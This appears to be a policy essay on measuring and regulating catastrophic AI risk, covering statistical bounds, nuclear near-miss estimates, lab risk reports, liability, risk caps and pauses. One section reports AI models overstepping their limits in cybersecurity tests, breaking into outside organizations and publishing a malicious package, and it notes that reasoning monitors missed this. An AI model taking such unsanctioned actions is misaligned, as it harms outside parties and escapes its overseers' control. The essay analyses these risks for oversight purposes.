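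An added probability can sometimes be measured even when the event is rare. Callahan and Mankin mention an older approach to climate liability: if warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it is responsible for two thirds of the risk that now exists. Scientists can estimate such a ratio because floods have happened many times and the physics is well understood. AI catastrophes have no such record, and how they would happen is not well understood.

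### What a clean record shows

The labs do have a record of runs that ended safely, which puts some limit on the risk. If n independent runs each carry the same risk p, the chance that all of them end safely is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For thirty safe runs, the rule puts the upper bound on the risk per run at 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. A risk of 9% per run is therefore compatible with the record, although thirty more runs at that risk would have a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe. This weakness remains however long the record is, because at the upper bound, the same number of runs again would have about a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe.

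Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 safe runs, or about 25 years for three labs that each do four major runs a year. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 250 years. To show that the risk was below three in a million, the limit Compton set for the first atomic test, the labs would need about a million safe runs.

These figures also hold only if every run is alike. If the next model resembles only the last three, only those three count, and the bound rises to 63%. If it can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, past runs provide no bound. Shared methods also reduce the number of independent trials, because thirty runs that would all fail for the same reason are closer to one trial than to thirty.

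Thirty safe runs are more likely if the risk is zero than if it is 9%, so the upper bound is not a best guess. Turning the runs into a single probability requires a prior view of how likely each level of risk was, as in the earlier example of safe and dangerous worlds.

### Nuclear near misses

People faced the same problem with nuclear war, and tried to learn more by counting the times it nearly happened. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) considers the first 66 years of the nuclear age, which passed without a general war between great powers. By the ordinary statistical test, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of such a war anywhere from zero to 4.4% (about 3/66). This range is too wide to show whether nuclear weapons had prevented one.

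Lundgren therefore estimates how often events occurred that could have started a nuclear war, and how likely each was to do so. He begins with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%. Lundgren starts from 21%, about midway between their estimates, and lowers it because no war followed. He assumes that the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as this one, which gives a 14.3% chance of war from all of them.

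Accidents and false alarms contribute more to the estimated risk of nuclear war. In 1979 a computer exercise made American screens show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw what looked like five incoming American missiles and reported them as a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence for this. Lundgren weights the known mishaps by how easily someone could have mistaken them for an attack, and adds others that he presumes went unreported. He puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War at 34.9%.

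Crises and accidents together give a 44.3% chance of nuclear war. The figure rises to 60.9% when Lundgren includes events that could have happened but did not, such as a conventional war that turned nuclear, or a major crisis in the years when both sides were under pressure to launch as soon as they saw a warning.

Much of this depends on the Petrov case. Lundgren counts it as the one mishap that the Soviet system mistook for an attack, even though the officer on duty reported a false alarm. Without it, the risk from accidents falls from 34.9% to 14.6%, and the total for crises and accidents falls from 44% to about 27%. Lundgren also halves or doubles ten inputs. The wider estimate is 16.4% if every change is optimistic and 94.7% if every change is pessimistic. A factor of two is a mild test, since Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the risk in a crisis they had both managed differed by a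 factor of more than thirty.

Scholars who think the risk was always low can accept that all of these incidents happened. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known of these nuclear optimists, argued that leaders who expect retaliation behave cautiously. On that view, a false alarm that somebody caught shows the safeguards working. A near miss gives some support to both sides, because it shows that things go wrong more often than a clean record suggests and that people recovered again. The outcome of the missile crisis does little to decide between them. Someone who began with equal confidence in Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates should still give Kennedy's about 37% of the weight afterward.

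Lundgren's work is a good reason not to treat 66 peaceful years as proof of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that the odds were worse than even.

### When AI models broke into real systems

AI labs now have their own incidents to interpret. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had set up the tests wrongly. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

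In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue the task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

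None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe, and the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Each incident involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination, concealment or further goals. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that AI systems seek power, but better evidence that a capable model can misread its situation and do harm that its developers neither intended nor noticed.

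Until July, Anthropic appeared to have had no such break-ins because nobody had searched its records properly. Tests before release had given no warning, and the company's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the January incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. In the rule of three, n should therefore include only the runs in which somebody would have noticed a failure.

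The incidents don't yield a stable failure rate either. The first three involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic had searched. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates, 0.004% and 21%, can both be correct because they describe different models under different conditions.

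Comparing models under the same conditions is more informative. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time. That suggests real improvement, though the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from incidents requires estimating how likely each incident was to escalate, as Lundgren did. If labs had ten such incidents a year and each had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1%. If the chance were one in a hundred, the yearly risk would be almost 10%. The incidents alone don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

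### Company risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own overall assessment of risk in regular reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of the recent incidents.

Anthropic supports the low rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also expects its safeguards to stop much of whatever remains. It infers low risk partly from the clean record of earlier Anthropic models. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they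 did, that record would be a poor guide.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report nowhere near sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

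The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because it is aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason will stop applying as models become more capable, which labs are racing to achieve.

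In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk by automating research and development. The claim drew on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

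In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw a great deal of private data for this work, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. So competition, which gives labs a reason to take the risk, also makes the risk harder for outsiders to measure.

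A rating can also be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse.

Risks accurately rated "low" can still add up to a substantial risk. If "low" meant a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every six months, and three labs each kept that rating for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 26%, assuming the risks were independent.

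### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Most existing methods depend on somebody observing bad behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke failures. All three can miss failures that are too rare to turn up or that a model shows only when it does not think it is being tested.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to avoid this limit with a plan described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026). Researchers would watch a model during training to detect the structure it acquires, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how it behaves. Combined with a description of the situations the model will face, the estimate would give the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if nobody had seen one. Developers could then train the model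 to lower that probability.

This would be much better than counting safe runs, but it is still a research program. It would also need a good description of the situations AI systems will face. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, because nobody had planned for one. An estimate based on the planned exercises could have been correct for those exercises and still missed the danger.

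### Comparing published probabilities

Surveys collect researchers' judgments of the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% for a question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability cannot be higher, and the answers must depend partly on the wording.

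Forecasters with good track records have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster, someone who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%. These forecasts predate the most capable models by several years, and skill at predicting elections and wars over a year or two may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

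The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate is about 200 times the superforecasters' figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the 75% assumes that a full-speed takeoff is under way. Gan reports that the project's estimate falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

| Source | Event | Condition or period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
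| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No condition or end date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Developers take the fastest possible route | About 50% |
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% |
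| AI Futures Project | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | A takeoff with assessed and capped risk | About 40% |

One person could hold several of these views at once. Someone who saw a 10% chance of a full-speed takeoff, accepted the 75% risk for that case and expected no danger otherwise would put the overall risk at 7.5%, within the range of the researchers' medians. The different conditions don't explain the whole gap between the estimates, because the superforecasters would have to think such a takeoff very unlikely or much safer to reach their lower figure. The 40% figure assumes that assessors can measure each company's risk well enough to enforce a cap, which METR's reviews suggest they cannot yet do.

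Rough figures can still be useful. In a paper on nuclear escalation, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that forecasts could in theory help governments decide how much time, money and political capital to spend on reducing a risk. A government that can only place the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between 5% and 40% can still conclude that the risk deserves more than a token effort.

Adding such figures across labs is a mistake, however, because the 75% already covers the whole industry. Counting it once for each of three labs would give 225%, and treating it as three independent risks would give 98%. Gan instead divides the cumulative hazard equally among the three labs.

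Because only one lab can win the race, the total risk of catastrophe is the average, not the sum, of the risks each lab would carry if it won, weighted by its chance of winning. If three labs are equally likely to win and would carry risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, the total risk is 20%.

Estimates are easier to compare when the same assessor examines several labs over the same period. METR piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even accurate figures for all four labs would not determine their combined risk, which also depends on how far the labs' failures share a common cause.

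## Which rules suit risk that adds up as probability?

Governments have long regulated accumulated damage by charging polluters for each unit they emit, capping total emissions, or letting victims sue. All three methods require someone to measure the pollution as it is emitted or the harm after it occurs. A training run that carries a small chance of catastrophe usually leaves nothing to measure, so these methods need changes before they can work on AI labs.

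### Charging for risk

Under a carbon price, a company pays for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Officials can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, and each tonne does about the same harm whoever emits it. The company cuts its emissions wherever that costs less than paying the price.

The equivalent for a lab would be a charge equal to the probability of catastrophe it adds, multiplied by the loss to everyone else. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $1,000 trillion. A lab planning a training run with a 0.01% risk would pay $100 billion, or $50 billion if better safeguards halved the risk. Because the lab pays before the run, the charge could work even if the catastrophe left no courts to award damages.

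The difficulty with this charge is that someone has to estimate the risk. If one assessor estimated it at 0.001% and another at 0.1%, their charges would be $10 billion and $1 trillion. People also disagree about how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but they can measure how many tonnes are emitted.

An exact charge on added probability would also give labs a discount for having reckless rivals, because a lab's risk adds less to the total when its rivals are dangerous. A regulator could avoid this by charging every lab the same rate per unit of hazard.

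### Sharing out a risk budget

A carbon budget caps total emissions and lets emitters trade permits within the cap. Suppose a government similarly decides that three labs may together run a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next year. If the labs' risks are independent and the budget is split equally, each lab may run a risk of p, where (1 − p)^3 = 0.99. This gives p ≈ 0.334%, so dividing 1% by three is accurate enough.

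If a fourth lab then starts up with the same allowance, the total risk rises to 1.33%. Bringing it back to 1% means cutting every lab's allowance to 0.251%. Carbon markets can make newcomers buy permits from existing emitters, and that could work for a lab within the government's reach. But if the fourth lab were abroad and ran a 5% risk, the total would be almost 6%, and shutting down all three domestic labs would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

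A shared cause can make the budget stricter than the government intended. If each lab's entire 0.334% comes from one flaw that all three share, the total risk is only 0.334%, about a third of the intended limit. The government might respond by allowing each lab 1%, but if the flaws turned out to be separate, the total would be almost 3%.

Trading makes this worse. Suppose one of the three labs fixes the shared flaw in its own models and sells its unused allowance to a rival, which uses it to take a new, unrelated risk of 0.334%. The labs hold as many permits as before, but the total risk has doubled to about 0.67%, because the shared flaw remains at the other two labs and the rival's new risk adds to it. Carbon trading works because one tonne can replace another, but risks are interchangeable in this way only if they are independent.

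### Capping the monthly risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several ways to pace American labs. One is a regime based on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), outside assessors would judge each company's risk and enforce a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month.

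A monthly cap limits how fast risk builds up, but not the total. Three companies that each stayed at 1% a month for 18 months would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a 42% chance of catastrophe. If development took 30 months instead, the same cap would allow a 59% chance. To limit the total, a government would have to lower the monthly cap as the development period grew longer.

OpenAI has introduced its own safety cases, and it now requires reviews before staff or customers can use a new model. These are company commitments, not backed by any government limit on how much risk an acceptable safety case may leave.

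A cap on hazard is also harder to obey than a cap on emissions. A factory that reaches its limit can close for the rest of the year, but a lab that stops training still has models in use. If the state hazard from those models alone exceeds the cap, slowing down will not bring the lab under it, and the lab must improve its safeguards or withdraw the models.

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The limit on delay matters because the AI Futures Project thinks a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading labs halted. In Gan's scenario, the cap for the whole industry is about 5% a month. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so the labs must halve the hazard almost six times to meet it.

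If the labs put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and the permitted delay extends the limit to 30 months. The labs therefore have enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, they cannot keep both promises, however they divide their computing power.

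Gan offers a schedule that works as long as productivity is at least 69% of what was assumed. The labs stop advancing for a year and put everything into safety research while their computing power quadruples. They can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

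Customers get no service for those 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If better evidence made the government confident that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4%.

A government could instead fix how labs use their computing power. The AI Futures Project's example reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Such a rule makes the speed of development predictable, which a cap on risk does not, but it leaves the risk uncertain. Inspectors could check the use of computing power more easily than a probability, though a lab might still label capability research as safety work.

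### Making labs pay for accidents

Liability rules don't require anyone to estimate risk in advance. After harm occurs, a court measures it and orders the company to pay. This works well enough for most industrial accidents, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful.

Suppose, however, that a lab with assets of $500 billion runs a 0.1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the lab cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $0.5 billion. Liability therefore gives it only a hundredth of the incentive it should have. If the damage were twice as large, the expected payment would stay the same, and the lab would have only a two-hundredth of the right incentive. If the catastrophe also destroyed the lab, liability would add no incentive, because the lab would lose everything anyway.

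LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on American law and insurance, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, meaning that a company pays even if it took reasonable care. It also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect a lab beforehand, and a lab that must buy cover can't rely on bankruptcy to avoid liability. But insurers also have limited assets, and none could pay for the collapse of civilization.

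In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation for the victim. When a company causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for, the court would also charge it for the risk of a larger one that no one could compensate for.

In the example, suppose the careless practice behind the 0.1% risk will also cause ten smaller accidents, each doing $100 million of damage. If courts add $5 billion to each award, the lab expects to pay an extra $50 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. These awards don't depend on courts still functioning after a catastrophe. Weil would make the extra damages largest where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one.

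Weil's damages might apply, for example, to the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026. The direct harm was modest, but an equally reckless and more capable model might do far more damage. Ordinary compensation would make Anthropic pay only for the harm that occurred, while Weil's damages would also make it pay for the larger danger.

A court would need to estimate that danger to set punitive damages, so the method still has the measurement problem. American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that such damages should rarely be ten or more times compensation, and in the example they are 50 times as large.

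A deeper objection is that the small accidents might never happen. A model that behaved well until it was strong enough to defeat its overseers would give courts no earlier cases to decide. Labs might also learn to prevent the embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making the catastrophic ones less likely. Weil's proposal therefore suits dangers that also produce frequent minor failures of the same kind.

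### Paying before deployment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by Tan, proposes requiring developers to place capital with an independent custodian before they deploy AGI. A developer would forfeit the capital if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

A forfeited deposit falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out as the shared loss does. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of a safe AGI, a loss of 100 for each player and an investment of 10, players rushed to deploy once the AGI was worth more than 12.5. But deployment made the two players better off in total only above 62.5. Tan calculates that a liability of twice one player's loss, here 200, closes this gap:

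(10 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 = 62.5.

The 0.2 appears because the calculation assumes that the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. Under the rule as Tan describes it, an uncertified leader always forfeits its deposit. A deposit of 40 would then be enough, since (10 + 40)/0.8 is also 62.5. This makes the scheme much more practical, but it also makes the deposit a charge on risk, which is difficult to set. And because a certified lab pays nothing, a careless certifier could make the scheme ineffective.

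Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the method would work best for severe disasters that people survive, and that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. But a developer that expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose even a very large deposit. His figure also counts only the two racers' losses, so it would be too low for two companies whose mistake could harm eight billion other people.

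### Sharing the prize

The alternative is to make winning less valuable. In Tan's example, the leader no longer rushes if the follower can expect 40% of the benefits. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 1,000, the required share increases only to 49%, and it never exceeds 50%, the point at which leading brings no advantage. The liability needed would rise from 200 to 2,000. Sharing the benefits therefore depends much less than liability does on knowing how bad a catastrophe would be.

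Developers can share the gains from winning through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues add this clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If firms would rather see profits go to a charity than to a rival, the clause reduces the effective enmity.

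Suppose two firms consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, but a donation to good causes only 20% as bad. If each pledges to donate half the prize if it wins, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. With the firms' capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 67% to 45%. Each firm's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36 of an undivided prize. Both firms gain from the pledge because the race is much more likely to end without a disaster.

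Each firm would still prefer that only its rivals signed. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined, so no firm can benefit by staying out. They also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. A more serious worry is that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Its rivals would then have little reason to trust the promise and slow down.

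Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. In his model, the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to. In practice, labs could publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. The model also leaves out people who might use those findings to build dangerous systems of their own.

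### Audits without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 deals with safety controls and leaves labs free to develop AI as fast as they like. The two-page document sets out four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
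2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Under the text, the four layers could later become law, but for now there are no penalties. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

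These controls could catch some dangers. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only after searching old records, and an auditor might have made it search sooner. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

Gan uses his model of three racing labs to estimate how much such an agreement could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

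The labs' response explains only part of this difference. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under the model's equations, so speeding up adds about eight percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fast race already under way.

The response may also be stronger in the model than it would be in practice. Labs that spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability have nothing left for customers, and Gan does not count the revenue they would lose. Real labs need that revenue to pay for their computers. Even so, an audit that makes each AI model safer leaves every lab with almost as much to gain from finishing first.

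### When a pause lowers the risk

If development later resumes on its old path, a pause only postpones the step hazard, while the state hazard of existing models continues. Total risk falls only if people learn enough in the meantime. For a short pause, Gan's model gives the condition

share of later hazard removed × hazard still ahead > hazard from existing models during the pause.

The answer depends on when the pause begins and what labs do with the computing power it frees. In the model, a month of pausing removes about 17% of all later hazard if that power goes to safety research, but only about 4% if all computing power serves customers. The table applies these rates to a one-month pause and shows the changes in cumulative hazard, which totals 1.39 for a full-speed takeoff.

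| Start of pause | Hazard added by longer exposure | Hazard removed, all computing power serving customers | Hazard removed, freed power used for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of takeoff | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Month 15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Month 17 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A pause at the beginning is very worthwhile, because the models are still weak and almost all the danger lies ahead. By month 15, a pause helps only if labs use it for safety research. By month 17, it makes matters worse even if they do, because the models are already dangerous and there is less future danger to reduce. A lab that paused then would do better if it also withdrew its strongest models.

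The case for an early pause weakens if what people learn from weak models doesn't apply to strong ones. In the table, if less than about 55% of the early learning carried over, a pause in month 15 would be more useful than one at the beginning. Waiting is risky, though, because nobody will know when the race has reached that point, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

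Delay also makes sick people wait longer for treatments that AI might help discover, and customers wait longer for better services. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, so a long national pause could give the lead to a less careful developer. That risk is a strong objection to one country pausing for a year, but a weaker objection to a delay of a few weeks.

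The end of a pause needs planning too. In Gan's model, a lab would have four times as much computing power after a year's pause. If it returned to spending half of that on capability research, it would advance twice as fast as before at the same level of capability. Unless a speed limit followed the pause, this faster progress would take away some of the time gained for safety research.

### Making a common rule hold

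A common rule on speed resembles a cartel agreement. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, and the common rule in Gan's model maximizes the labs' joint profits.

American law allows some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the speed limit itself, because the labs would then be obeying a law rather than a private agreement.

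Any such rule would need enforcement, because a lab that secretly sped up would improve its chance of winning while its rivals waited. Tan warns that better monitoring could also make the end of a race more dangerous, because a lab that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, which would make finishing second less frightening.

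A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than a limit on risk, because inspectors can count chips. For example, Keep the Future Human, a website that argues for restraint, proposes that the US government tell companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 arithmetic operations. The order would cover companies based in the United States, companies that do business there, and users of American-made chips. The government would also start talks with other countries and encourage them to do the same.

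Those talks have poor prospects for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal just after the accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A rule binding only American labs could still remove much of the race among them, but it could not stop a Chinese lab from taking the risks they avoided.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and let other countries join later. Better algorithms and hardware keep making dangerous systems easier to train, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more risk every year. A technical body would therefore update the treaty's limits as the field developed. The treaty would also restrict some kinds of research for the same reason, but inspectors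 can find a large data center far more easily than a small team working on a better algorithm.
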